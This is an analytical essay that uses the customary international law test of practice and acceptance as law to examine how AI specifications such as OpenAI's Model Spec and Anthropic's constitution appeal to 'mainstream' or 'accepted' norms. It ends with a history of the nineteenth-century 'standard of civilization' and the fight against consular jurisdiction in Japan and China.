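# Whose established usage counts when AI specifications appeal to accepted norms

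## How custom becomes law, and what AI specifications borrow from it

Customary international law (custom, for short) is the unwritten law that arises from a general practice of states that they accept as law. For example, courts in one country turn away many kinds of lawsuit against the government of another. A state that claims this immunity claims it as a right, and a state that grants it accepts that it has to. Governments also roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but none of them believes that international law requires the carpet. It is mere usage, a regular practice that nobody regards as binding.

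Companies that build AI models now face a version of the same question. In the documents they publish on how their models should behave, they often justify a behaviour by appealing to what is "mainstream", "accepted" or commonly agreed. Whether that justification holds depends on whose habits the phrase refers to, and on whether those people think the habit binds them. International lawyers have worked on both points for about a century and have developed a method whose faults are well known.

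### The two elements of custom

The International Court of Justice, the main court of the United Nations, decides disputes between states. Article 38 of its Statute lists the sources of law its judges apply, including "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law" (Article 38(1)(b)). A committee of jurists under the League of Nations proposed this phrase in 1920 for the Court's predecessor, and the present Statute kept it unchanged in 1945. Critics have called it imprecise, and read literally it is backwards, because the practice is evidence of the custom. But lawyers still use the two-part test it contains, which requires a general practice and its acceptance as law.

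One half is state practice, which is what states do, including their official statements, laws and court decisions, and sometimes their inaction. The other is acceptance as law, or *opinio juris*, which requires that states follow the practice because they believe they have a legal right or duty to do so. Neither half is enough alone. The International Law Commission is a body of legal experts that the UN General Assembly set up to codify and develop international law. Its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) describes practice without acceptance as at most a non-binding usage, and a belief about the law without practice as "mere aspiration".

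In 1960 the International Court of Justice rejected Portugal's claim that its soldiers and armed police had a right to cross Indian territory to reach Portuguese enclaves. They had often crossed before, but they had needed permission. The Court held that a passage which needs permission is not a passage as of right, even if, as Portugal argued, nobody had ever refused it. The Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons dealt with something closer to the reverse. A legal conviction against using the weapons was beginning to form among states, but the practice of deterrence remained strong, and the tension between the two stood in the way of a customary rule specifically banning their use.

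Finding no rule is an ordinary result of the test. In 1950 Colombia relied on a supposed custom that let a state granting diplomatic asylum make a final decision, on its own, about how to classify the fugitive's offence. Colombia had many examples, but it lost the point because the judges found so much contradiction and political expediency in the record that they could not identify a settled usage.

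### The 2018 conclusions as a procedure

The Commission took up the identification of custom in 2012 and appointed the British lawyer Michael Wood as Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares a topic and proposes the text. Wood wrote five reports, and the Commission adopted a first version of the conclusions in 2016. It sent that version to governments for comment and adopted the final sixteen conclusions, with commentaries, in 2018. *Identification of customary international law*, a summary on the International Law Commission's website, gives these dates. According to United Nations records, the Assembly's legal committee passed the draft resolution on the conclusions without a vote. In December 2018 the full Assembly "took note" of the conclusions and brought them to the attention of states and anyone else who has to identify custom.

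Taking note of the conclusions did not turn them into a treaty, and no state has to follow them. The Commission says in the United Nations commentaries that its findings about custom can have particular value because of its mandate, its surveys of practice and its exchanges with governments, and that this value depends above all on how states receive the work. Its view may deserve slightly less weight because it is describing its own standing, though the Court has also recognised the value of its work. A better reason for relying on the conclusions is that they organise a method already in use. The Court was applying the two-element test in the cases above decades before Wood's first report.

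They are also narrower than they may look. They concern how to identify an existing rule, and they do not deal systematically with how rules come into being. They also do not settle in general who has the burden of proof.

A lawyer who wants to establish a customary rule begins by collecting examples of state practice. Conduct by any branch of a state counts, whether a statute, a judgment, a diplomatic protest or a naval patrol. Inaction counts only if it was deliberate, and a secret policy does not count until other states learn of it. No form of practice outranks another in the abstract, but the lawyer has to weigh all the available practice of each state together. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy, for example, a judgment of Greece's supreme court seemed to help Italy's argument that immunity does not cover the acts of armed forces in wartime. But the Greek government had refused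 to enforce that judgment, a special supreme court in Greece had taken the opposite view, and the first court had later changed its position. The International Court of Justice concluded that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument.

Companies, charities and private individuals do not make custom. Their conduct matters only indirectly, for instance when states have endorsed or reacted to it. This matters for AI specifications because almost all the usage that an AI developer can appeal to is that of private people.

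Lawyers look for evidence of acceptance separately from evidence of practice, because states do many things regularly out of courtesy, convenience or political calculation, and regularity alone doesn't establish law. The same document may be evidence of both, but the lawyer has to examine it separately for each. A national judgment, for example, is a piece of practice and may also contain the judges' view of what international law requires. The lawyer also has to consider the states in a position to react to a practice, not only those that engage in it. Proving what a state believes is hard, and some of the usual ways of doing so are circular.

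The practice must also be general, meaning widespread, representative and consistent enough to support a rule. No set number of states or length of time is required, and not every state has to have taken part. The participants should reflect the regions and interests at stake, and must include the states that the rule affects most. Some inconsistency is tolerable, but too much prevents a practice from supporting a rule. The Court declined to treat a ten-mile limit as a general rule, for example, because some states used it in measuring their waters while others used different limits.

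The Commission deals with generality before acceptance. There is a case for reversing the order, because acceptance must also be broad and representative, and someone who already has evidence of both practice and acceptance can test them the same way. This is compatible with the commentaries, under which a lawyer may even start with a written text that appears to express a legal conviction and then look for the practice.

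A state that objected while a customary rule was forming, and kept objecting, may be exempt from it. A limited group of states, such as those of one region, may also have its own customary rule.

### What an AI specification is

An AI specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published one called the Model Spec since 2024. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its competitor Anthropic calls the equivalent document for its Claude models a constitution and published the current version in January 2026.

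The companies write these documents themselves. Anyone at OpenAI may propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from across the company's departments approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic's constitution has two lead authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, and a longer list of contributors that includes several Claude models. The company also asked outside experts for comments while writing it.

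OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for human readers, so that employees, users and critics can argue about intended behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write primarily for the model, and they generally prefer cultivating judgment to laying down strict rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly describes OpenAI's approach as one of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as one of character and virtue. For appeals to usage, this difference is probably smaller than it seems, because a rule that points to accepted norms and a general disposition to act decently both leave the model to work out what is accepted.

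A model's behaviour comes from training, so a specification does not control it in the way that source code controls a program. OpenAI calls its own specification "an interface, not an implementation". Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text and picks up a great deal about what people do, say and approve of. Post-training then uses examples, ratings or written principles to shape how the model answers.

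A specification affects a model mostly during post-training. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to use law in designing AI systems, describes the common method: humans or AI systems judge a model's outputs against a list of specifications, typically written by the developer, and further training moves the model toward outputs that fit the list better. To produce training material, Anthropic also has Claude use the constitution to write conversations in which the document might be relevant, write responses in line with it, and rank possible responses. Some systems can consult a specification while they work out an answer.

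Models' behaviour matches their specifications only loosely. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Training may lag behind a revision or accidentally teach something that contradicts the text. It cannot cover every situation users bring, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new cases.

Some specifications tell a model to follow social norms. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported that OpenAI's October revision added a default of this kind. No drafter could list all the norms. Suppose a user asks for help declining an invitation to a cousin's wedding. People in different places would disagree about whether the user owes the cousin a reason or a gift. The model will base its answer on what it learned in pretraining, as adjusted by whatever post-training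 rewarded. Askell and colleagues expect something like this in general, since they write that Claude's reasoning will by default draw on human concepts, given how much human text went into its training. Most of the evidence for what the norms are is therefore in the training data, which the person who put the word "norms" in the specification may never have examined.

### Why compare them, and where the comparison first gives way

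An appeal to usage is a clause that justifies a behaviour by what people commonly do or accept. Like a claim of custom, it infers what ought to be done from what is done and accepted. International law allows that inference only if the participants also regard the practice as law, and it requires separate evidence that they do.

In both settings, someone also has to choose the evidence. A lawyer decides which states' archives to consult and which languages to read, and the other side can attack the selection. A developer makes comparable choices when it assembles training text and recruits people to rate answers, and when a drafter imagines what an ordinary person would find acceptable. Outsiders have more trouble contesting these choices. Kolt and colleagues complain that key decisions, including which principles go into a specification, are often opaque and receive too little public input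 or scrutiny.

Usage alone seems to be enough for much of what specifications contain. A model can greet people in the customary way without anyone proving that the greeting is obligatory, and a developer might say that it only wants a polite product and never claimed to be finding law. That defense is much weaker where a clause uses common opinion as a reason to refuse a request, correct the user, or present one side of a dispute as settled. The usage is then supposed to justify something to a person who may not share it, so it is fair to ask for the kind of evidence that a claim of obligation needs.

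The comparison is weakest on who makes the rules and for whom. The governments whose conduct and convictions create a customary rule are mostly the ones bound by it, whereas a specification is a private document that a company writes and applies to its users. By the Commission's own terms, a company's conduct cannot create or express custom, so a specification can borrow the method of customary law but not its legal standing.

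States can also object while a rule is forming. Users have some voice, since OpenAI collects public feedback and has changed the Model Spec in response, and a user can override many of the default behaviours. But the company decides which behaviours users can override, and it can replace the text at any time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and another version followed in October 2026.

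Customary law and AI specifications also treat departures from a rule differently. If a state acts against a customary rule but defends itself by pointing to an exception within it, the Court treats the defence as confirming the rule. If training has taught a model to act against the Model Spec, OpenAI treats the mismatch as a serious bug and chooses whether to adjust the behaviour or the document.

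Kolt and colleagues attribute the advantages of using law to guide AI mainly to law's public legitimacy, which in a democracy ideally rests on transparent and accountable procedures. A developer who copies the method for identifying custom does not acquire that legitimacy. Custom is also a questionable source of it, because governments made custom among themselves, and for a long time only some governments counted.

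A reviewer can still apply the lawyers' steps to a clause, with some additions. The reviewer first finds the appeal to usage, writes down the claim being made, and checks who is included in the group whose usage counts. The reviewer then gathers evidence of practice, notes whose practice is missing, and separates what people do from what they accept as binding. The next steps are to choose what to count and test whether the usage is general. Finally, the reviewer decides how to treat silence, objection and local usage.

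## Find the appeal to usage in a specification and state what it claims

Appeals to usage are easy to miss because they often consist of a single word. For example, a drafter may write that a model should treat "mainstream" views differently from fringe ones, or that it should behave "appropriately". Each word implies a claim about what some group of people do or approve of, and the reviewer has to write out that claim as a full sentence that could be false.

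An appeal to usage usually makes one of four claims. The first is that people do something, as when a model ends a business letter with "Yours sincerely" because letter writers do. The second is that people accept something as right, as most mourners would say of keeping their voices down at a funeral. The third is that a named text, such as a statute or a declaration, requires the behaviour. The fourth is only that a model needs some starting point and this one is convenient. Claims about conduct and acceptance match the two elements of customary international law, state practice and *opinio juris*. Relying on a text is more like relying on a treaty, and a convenient default has no real counterpart in the law of custom.

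A quick way to classify a clause is to ask what would show the drafter to be wrong. Counting how many people follow a practice can refute a claim about conduct. Refuting a claim about acceptance takes evidence of what people think they owe one another, which is harder to get. A claim about a text is wrong if the text contains no such requirement, and a default is wrong if it serves users badly. If nothing would show the drafter to be wrong, the clause probably expresses the company's own preference, and it would be more honest to state it as one.

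"Norm" is the hardest term to interpret, because it can mean either what is normal or what is required. OpenAI has also given different reasons for following norms. The first Model Spec, in 2024, included respect for social norms and applicable law under the objective "Reflect well on OpenAI", so the reason was the company's reputation (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). The default added in October 2026 refers to the social and professional norms of the setting. It belongs to a value called "Act with care", and the stated concern is for people who appear in the model's work or rely on its results (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記*, 2026).

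The change of reason affects whose norms count. A company that wants to protect its reputation needs to know what would offend the people who can embarrass it, such as journalists, customers and legislators. If it wants to take care of the people a task affects, it needs to know what they expect, and most of them can't embarrass it.

"The norms of the setting" is still better than "norms" alone because it points to a group. It works best where a profession has written its norms down, as doctors and accountants have. It works less well if a user in Osaka asks the model to chase a late payment from a business customer in Texas, because the two may disagree about how blunt a first reminder should be.

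The October 2026 version also uses convention as a threshold. Under its revised rule on side effects, as 日本時事新聞 paraphrases it, the model needs explicit and specific permission before it affects other people more badly than social convention allows. Effects within convention presumably need no such permission. Suppose a user tells the model to reserve a public tennis court for every free evening next month. Some players would call that rude and others would call it organised. The rule makes a claim about what people accept, and the acceptance that ought to matter is mostly that of the people who can't get a court, who are not in the conversation.

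### The Model Spec's rule on objectivity

One section of the Model Spec, "Assume an objective point of view", contains all four kinds of claim in about a page. The wording discussed here is from the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). A chapter on honesty and transparency has since replaced "Seek the truth together", the chapter that held this section, but objectivity remains a default. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that under the October revision a model may take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. Newsroom America adds that the model should not infer a wish for a partisan answer from what it thinks the user wants to hear. Since single adjectives matter here, and Mowshowitz found many small edits in the October text, anyone reviewing the current version should check each phrase against it.

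In the 2025 wording, how the model should respond depends on the kind of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, it should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a matter of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally present the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But if the question concerns a fundamental violation of human rights, the model should clearly state that the violation is wrong.

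One sentence then covers "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions or institutions", which the model should present with proper cultural context while representing the group with respect. "Less mainstream" has no fixed meaning until someone specifies a place. Sikhism is a minority religion in Canada but the majority religion in the Indian state of Punjab, and a monarchy is ordinary in Denmark but would be odd in Uruguay. Read literally, the phrase makes a claim about conduct, namely that fewer people follow this tradition than some other one. A census could settle that for a given population, but the drafter didn't name one. The model will probably treat as mainstream whatever its training text presents without explanation.

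The clause mentions cultural context only for less mainstream institutions, which also implies that mainstream ones can go without it, even though jury trials and white weddings are customs of particular people too.

Under the Model Spec, a model discussing a topic with several perspectives should describe the significant ones fairly and divide its attention among them in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidence can conflict. Astrology has many adherents and no good evidence, while a newly proved mathematical result may be known to hardly anyone. This section of the Model Spec has no rule for weighing one against the other. For factual questions, the emphasis on scientific support probably resolves the conflict. For moral questions, there is often little that counts as evidence, so the model has to rely mostly on acceptance.

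So the reviewer has to ask whose acceptance counts. For example, a large share of Indian families, and many people elsewhere in South Asia and the Middle East, would agree that parents should have a say in whom their children marry, while most Americans would find the idea intrusive. An answer that divided its space by world opinion would look quite different from one that divided it by American opinion, and both would comply with the clause. Acceptance among specialists, ChatGPT users, or publishers of the clause's "reliable sources" would give other answers.

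The Model Spec's sample answers don't help to choose. When asked whether to raise taxes on the wealthy, the model gives one paragraph to the case for and one to the case against. This even split may be sensible, but nothing in the example connects it with how many people hold either view.

OpenAI's own test for a good rule is whether two readers can agree that a given answer clearly follows or breaks it. "Level of acceptance" fails that test whenever the readers have different populations in mind. OpenAI also reports that real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. It means consensus among its own staff, which shows that they can agree on a text but not whether anyone else accepts what it says.

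### The neutral default and its exceptions

The instruction to take no stance on moral questions makes a more modest claim. OpenAI justifies it by saying that an assistant's goal is to assist humanity, not to shape it. It concedes that the principle may be controversial, because the model may stay neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong. It doesn't argue that most people are neutral about euthanasia or think neutrality is right. Neutrality is a default, and OpenAI says elsewhere that defaults of this strength are anchors for trust and predictability that only an explicit instruction can override. Supporting this default requires evidence about whether users can form their own views from such answers and whether people on different sides of a question find the answers fair.

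The default still contains a claim about usage. To present "social norms" on euthanasia, the model has to describe what they are, and that description can be wrong or leave people out. A reviewer should therefore check the neutral stance and the content of the neutral answer separately.

The exception for fundamental human rights violations belongs with claims about texts, although it doesn't name one. The 2025 version gives genocide and slavery as examples. Both are easy cases, and both are prohibited by peremptory norms, the few rules of international law from which no state may depart. If the exception covers only violations of those rules, the list is short and fairly settled. If "fundamental" takes in everything in the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the exception also covers freedom of religion, equal rights in marriage and the right to form trade unions. The model would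 then have to give up its neutrality on whether blasphemy should be a crime. OpenAI's own example of a question for neutrality is euthanasia, where one side relies on the right to life and the other on the right to private life.

The same version opens with a list of "red-line principles" on what OpenAI's models must never facilitate, including genocide, torture, human trafficking and forced labour. Mowshowitz found these unchanged in October 2026. Treaties define all four terms, so a drafter who wanted to give the exception a clear boundary could start by citing those definitions.

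Another exception covers cases with "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective". In these cases the model should answer plainly, and the example is whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. This amounts to a claim that almost everyone accepts the answer. The claim is harmless in that example, but in any less absurd case the word "valid" lets whoever applies the rule discount the people who disagree. The reviewer should ask for evidence of a serious search for dissent, including which dissenters the drafter found and why they didn't count.

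### The two answers about the jirga

OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample answers, some of which it marks as violations. In one example, a user asks what a jirga is and whether people still use them in Afghanistan. A jirga is a council of elders that settles disputes under Pashtunwali, the customary law of the Pashtuns. The example is a good test for a clause about accepted norms because a jirga applies its own customs.

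The answer that OpenAI approves describes the jirga and says that people value it for locally trusted, culturally rooted decisions, especially where access to formal courts is limited. It mentions that some rulings have been criticized for departing from national law or international human rights standards, and ends by saying that jirgas remain important to many communities. The two-sentence answer marked as a violation calls the jirga a tribal council and says that people still use jirgas, but that "they should likely be supplanted by modern courts". OpenAI's note calls this judgmental and lacking in cultural respect.

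The approved answer is clearly better, but it is vague where a reviewer would want to know more. The user asked about conduct, whether people still use jirgas, but the approved answer describes acceptance, saying that people value them and find them important. Only the rejected answer states outright that people use them.

"Valued" also leaves out who values the jirga. Jirga members are usually men, and women seldom speak for themselves there. An elder who decides a land dispute and a widow who loses her field by his decision belong to the same community, but perhaps only one of them values the jirga. Afghan women's groups have made the criticism for years, but it is also unattributed, so a reader might guess that it comes from foreign organisations.

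Whether jirgas are "less mainstream" also depends on where. The Afghanistan Human Development Report of 2007 estimated that jirgas and similar councils settled about 80% of the country's disputes. The figure is old, and the Taliban, who returned to power in 2021, run their own courts. But if it was even roughly right, the state court was the less mainstream institution in Afghanistan at the time. Both sample answers nevertheless use courts as the standard of comparison. The rejected one recommends replacing jirgas with courts, and the approved one attributes the popularity of jirgas partly to a lack of courts.

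In another example in the same section, a user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day, without naming the country. OpenAI approves an answer that agrees warmly and mentions no criticism, and marks as a violation one that brings up the nation's history and its marginalised communities. The approved answers therefore endorse a national holiday without criticism, but include criticism in a respectful account of a Pashtun council. This may be only because one user wants reassurance and the other wants information. To check, a reviewer should swap the forms of the questions and ask the model "Is it OK to take my dispute to a jirga?" and "What is Independence Day, and do people still celebrate it?"

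Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have overdetermined answers and so give no guidance in difficult cases. This older pair of answers has the same problem. The rejected answer is curt, gives no context and recommends abolition, so a reader cannot tell which of these faults was enough to make it a violation.

A harder case would be *baad*, a practice in which a jirga settles a killing by having the offender's family give a girl in marriage to the victim's family. If a user asks whether that is wrong, the rule about respect for less mainstream traditions conflicts with the exception for human rights violations. Legal texts would resolve the conflict. A 1956 UN convention classes giving a woman in marriage for payment, where she has no right to refuse, as a practice similar to slavery. *Baad* closely resembles that practice, and Afghanistan itself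 made *baad* a crime by decree in 2009. The model could then say that *baad* is wrong, and on whose authority, without judging jirgas in general.

Citing texts would also make the approved answer's remark about human rights standards, "some rulings have drawn criticism", more precise and let users check it. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said in a 2007 general comment that a state may recognise customary courts' binding judgments only under certain conditions. The courts must keep to minor matters and meet the basic requirements of a fair trial, state courts must validate the judgments, and the parties must be able to challenge them. Afghanistan and Pakistan are both parties to the Covenant.

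### Specifications that name their values

Some rule-makers name a source instead of using an adjective like "mainstream". China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require those who provide or use such services to uphold the "core socialist values". The Communist Party set out these twelve terms in 2012, and they include prosperity, democracy, the rule of law, patriotism and friendship. The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China.

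The question "accepted by whom?" is easy to answer here, because the Party chose the list of values and the state enforces it. The requirement doesn't depend on whether most Chinese people hold these values, so a survey could neither support nor refute it. This makes the requirement clear, but it also means that a user who disagrees has nothing to appeal to.

Naming the core values still leaves their meaning open, and "harmony" could justify almost any refusal. Most of their practical meaning comes from documents like the detailed security requirements a Chinese standards committee published in 2024, which break violations of the values into specific risks and set pass rates for test questions. The Measures also rely partly on usage, because the same article requires respect for social morality and ethics, and applying that requirement means looking at what people accept.

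OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec lists five values, such as minimising harm and acting with care. According to 日本時事新聞, it adds that these don't limit the range of human values the model should respect. No one has set out that range in writing, so this statement raises the questions about acceptance again.

Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the current one never uses the term "human rights", as Mor, Abend, Keydar and Shany point out (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). The current 84-page document does list several values that overlap with human rights law, including privacy, education and political freedom, but it no longer ties such values to a text from outside the company.

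Anthropic called the Declaration, which it used in 2023, one of the most representative sources of human values it could find. It reasoned that people from different legal and cultural backgrounds had drafted the text and that all the members of the United Nations had ratified it at least in part. The claim about ratification is legally imprecise, because states don't ratify declarations. But the argument shows that a drafter who names a text may still rely on its acceptance to explain the choice.

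### Human rights instruments as the anchor

Mor and colleagues think the omission is a mistake because international human rights would have given the constitution an internationally legitimate foundation and a common language for a model that people use under many legal systems. They also point out that companies already have human rights responsibilities under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, and that governments and international bodies have produced a growing set of human rights standards for AI. One of the four wrote a proposal for an international AI bill of human rights, so they are not neutral. They mostly welcome the constitution's broad wording and don't want to turn all of it into strict rules. But they find the list of seven things Claude must never do too vague, and they would add serious human rights harms to it.

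Their discussion of broad standards gives a further reason to name a text. Compared with a rule, a standard shifts power from whoever writes it to whoever applies it, and it is more open to biased application. Claude itself applies the standards in its constitution. If it gives a user's privacy too little weight, the user can point to the word "privacy" in the constitution and argue about what it means. If the constitution named the Universal Declaration, the user could point to Article 12 and to decades of decisions by courts and UN committees on the corresponding treaty rights.

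One objection is that human rights texts have contested origins too. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with Saudi Arabia, South Africa and the Soviet bloc among the eight abstentions. The United Nations then had 58 members, and most of Africa was under colonial rule. A year earlier, the American Anthropological Association had warned the drafters against a statement of rights conceived only in the terms of Western Europe and America. On this view, replacing "mainstream" with "human rights" only hides the same selection of peoples behind a more respectable name, as international lawyers once did with "civilized nations".

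Defenders answer that the drafting was less Western than the vote suggests. Peng Chun Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon were among the most influential drafters, and Hansa Mehta of India had "all men" changed to "all human beings" in Article 1. Defenders also point to the Declaration's later support. In 1960, after many former colonies had joined the UN, the General Assembly called on all states to observe the Declaration in the same resolution that demanded an end to colonial rule. More than 170 states have since joined each of the two covenants of 1966, which turned most of the Declaration into binding treaties.

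The reply answers the charge about origins well, because people who had no vote in 1948 later adopted the text and used it against those who had. It is weaker against the charge about whose acceptance counts, because governments ratified the treaties, and several of them treat their own citizens' views with contempt. The reply also appeals to acceptance, but unlike an appeal to what is "mainstream", it can be checked against a public record of which states joined, when they joined, and which articles they refused by entering reservations. For example, Saudi Arabia has not joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and the United States has not ratified its counterpart on economic and social rights.

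Human rights instruments would still replace only some appeals to usage. They suit clauses that require a model to call something wrong, or to refuse a request because of what it would do to somebody. They contain almost nothing about how much space to give each side of a tax debate, or how to decline a wedding invitation. They also do not resolve hard conflicts, such as those between free expression and protection from incitement, although they supply tests for handling them. Because they bind states, a company adopts them by choice and could stop, as Anthropic's change of text between 2023 and 2026 shows.

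A drafter might therefore cite an instrument wherever a clause is used to condemn or refuse something. For other clauses, the drafter might either name the population that "accepted" refers to or admit that the clause is a default. The table sorts the clauses above in this way.

| Clause | Type of claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Context and respect for "less mainstream" traditions (Model Spec, 2025) | People do something | Figures on how many people follow the tradition, in a named place and period |
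| Attention in proportion to "level of acceptance" (Model Spec, 2025) | People accept something as right or true | The views of a named population, with a rule for cases where acceptance and evidence diverge |
| No stance on moral questions (Model Spec, 2025) | Convenient default | Tests of whether users on different sides find the answers fair and useful |
| Plain answers where there is no "valid opposing perspective" (Model Spec, 2025) | Practically everyone accepts something | A documented search for dissent, with reasons for discounting any that turns up |
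| Exception for fundamental human rights violations (Model Spec, 2025) | A text requires it, but the clause names none | The instrument and article, the states that have accepted it, and their reservations |
| Following the norms of the setting (Model Spec, October 2026) | People do something, accept it as right, or both | Identification of the setting, then separate evidence of conduct and of felt obligation |
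| Permission for side effects beyond social convention (Model Spec, October 2026) | People accept something as right | The views of those who would bear the effects |
| Reference to the Universal Declaration (Claude's constitution, 2023) | A named text supports it | The article relied on, and how courts and UN committees have read the matching treaty right |
| Core socialist values (China's Interim Measures, 2023) | A named text requires it | The official list, and the standards that regulators use to apply it |

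## Check who is admitted, using the abandoned standard of civilization

When a clause appeals to what people accept, only some people's acceptance counts, and there is usually no written rule for whose. Nineteenth-century international lawyers did have a rule that only "civilized" states had full standing under international law, and their conditions for joining became known as the standard of civilization. The standard is a useful warning for a reviewer because many of these lawyers were sincere and some of their conditions were reasonable, yet one group of countries still ended up judging the rest of the world by its own habits.

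### What a state had to show, and to whom

*The Return of the Standard of Civilization* (Fidler, 2001) takes the standard's conditions from a 1984 study by Gerrit Gong. A non-Western country had to protect the basic rights of foreigners, as Westerners understood those rights. It needed written laws and courts of a Western type, institutions to conduct diplomacy, and a bureaucracy able to run a government and organise the country's defence. It also had to obey international law and conform to the customs and mores that Western societies accepted.

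Most of this list concerns whether a foreign merchant could live and trade safely, and there was reason to worry about that. In January 1785, Chinese officials at Canton strangled a British ship's gunner whose salute had accidentally killed two Chinese people. Courts in both China and Japan could still lawfully torture suspects in the 1870s. But the condition about customs and mores has little to do with safety, and the one about obeying international law held other countries to rules that European states had made without them.

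In 1883 James Lorimer, who taught law at the University of Edinburgh, divided humanity into three concentric zones, which he called civilised, barbarous and savage. He assigned full political recognition to the states of Europe, the parts of their colonies where people of European descent lived, and the independent states of the Americas. He assigned partial recognition to Turkey, Persia, China, Siam, Japan and the states of Central Asia, and "natural, or mere human recognition" to everybody else.

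Lorimer's neutral-sounding formal requirement was that a state have the will and the power to reciprocate the recognition it asked for. He would presume the will unless something disproved it, but he treated Islam as disproof and wondered whether the Turks belonged to the "progressive races" at all. He openly acknowledged that each existing state decided both what the requirements were and whether a newcomer met them, so it could "twist both facts and law" to suit its passions or prejudices.

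Lassa Oppenheim's *International Law. A Treatise* (1912), for decades a standard textbook in English, has a milder version. To join the "Family of Nations", a state had to be civilised, be in constant contact with the members and consent to international law, and the members had to consent to its admission. A state counted as civilised if it could understand international law and act on it, whether or not it was Christian. Oppenheim accepted that China, Persia, Siam, Morocco and Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) were "certainly civilised States", but thought their civilisation had not yet reached the necessary condition. He therefore placed them inside the family for some purposes and outside it for others, although China, Persia and Siam had already taken part in the Hague Peace Conferences. He wrote that full membership depended "entirely upon their own efforts", which seems inconsistent with his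 condition that the existing members had to agree.

His list of members shows how little the conditions constrained existing members. The old members admitted any new Christian state in Europe to what he called the "charmed circle". The Congo Free State also belonged, from the Berlin Conference of 1884–1885 until Belgium annexed it in 1908. It was the private colony of King Leopold II of Belgium, whose agents collected rubber through forced labour, hostage-taking and mutilation. Turkey, by contrast, had joined by treaty in 1856, and foreign consuls there were still trying their own nationals in 1912.

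A country that failed the standard but kept its independence usually had to accept consular jurisdiction of this kind, under which Westerners living there answered to their own consul under their own law. Many other countries lost their independence, and Linklater (2016) notes in *The ‘Standard of Civilisation’ in World Politics* that international lawyers used the standard to defend the European right to colonise and control them. International law did not protect peoples outside the family of nations. Oppenheim wrote that its members dealt with these peoples at their own discretion, in a way that was often "arbitrary and barbarous".

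Some lawyers thought the standard was itself a rule of customary international law. Fidler cites Georg Schwarzenberger, who held that it was one from the middle of the nineteenth century. If so, the evidence for the rule was circular, because only the practice of civilized states counted towards custom, so the practice of the countries the rule excluded could not count against it.

### Japan passed, and China waited

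In 1858, four years after American warships forced it to open its ports, Japan signed treaties with the United States, Britain, France, Russia and the Netherlands. The treaties fixed low tariffs and placed foreigners in Japan under their own consuls, but gave Japanese people abroad nothing similar.

The sinking of the British steamer *Normanton* off Japan in 1886 showed many Japanese the harm of leaving British defendants to British courts. The captain and the European crew escaped in lifeboats, but all 25 Japanese passengers drowned. No Japanese judge could hear the case, and a British inquiry in Kobe cleared the captain. After a public outcry, a British court in Yokohama convicted him and sentenced him to three months in prison, but the families received no compensation.

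By then the government that took power in 1868 was remaking the legal system, partly to get rid of these courts. It abolished judicial torture in 1879. A French jurist, Gustave Boissonade, drafted a penal code that took effect in 1882. A constitution followed in 1889, and then civil and commercial codes, largely on German models. Officials also tried to meet the condition about manners by building a Western-style hall in Tokyo, the Rokumeikan, and holding balls there for foreign diplomats.

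In the 1880s Japanese ministers offered to seat foreign judges in Japanese courts as a transitional step, and the public took the offer as an insult. In 1889 a nationalist who opposed the compromise threw a bomb at the foreign minister, Ōkuma Shigenobu, who lost a leg.

Britain finally agreed on 16 July 1894 to give up its courts in Japan after at least five more years, and Japan promised to have all its new legal codes in force before then. The other powers signed similar treaties. The foreign courts lost their jurisdiction in the summer of 1899, although Japan did not recover full control of its tariffs until 1911.

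Historians can read this as a success for law reform or for armed force. Britain signed several days before Japan and China began fighting, so Japan's victory can't explain the British decision, and the promise about the codes suggests that the British did care about courts. But most other powers signed during or after the war, and Oppenheim dates Japan's place among the Great Powers from that war. Okakura Kakuzō, a Japanese writer on art, remarked bitterly in 1906 that Westerners had called Japan barbarous while it practised the arts of peace, and civilised once it began mass slaughter in Manchuria.

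China's experience supports Okakura. Britain and the United States had obtained consular jurisdiction there in the 1840s. In 1902 Britain promised to give it up once satisfied with Chinese law and its administration, and the United States made a similar promise in 1903. China abolished judicial torture in 1905 and had a modern civil code by 1931. An international commission examined its courts in 1926 and advised against giving up the foreign jurisdiction yet. The commission rightly objected that military commanders interfered with the judges. But Germany had lost its privileges after the First World War, and the Soviet Union gave up its own in 1924. So Chinese courts were trying Germans and Russians while the British and American governments considered the same courts unfit to try their citizens.

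Britain and the United States signed away their rights in China in January 1943, when China was their ally against Japan. Japanese troops then held Shanghai and most of the other ports where the rights had mattered.

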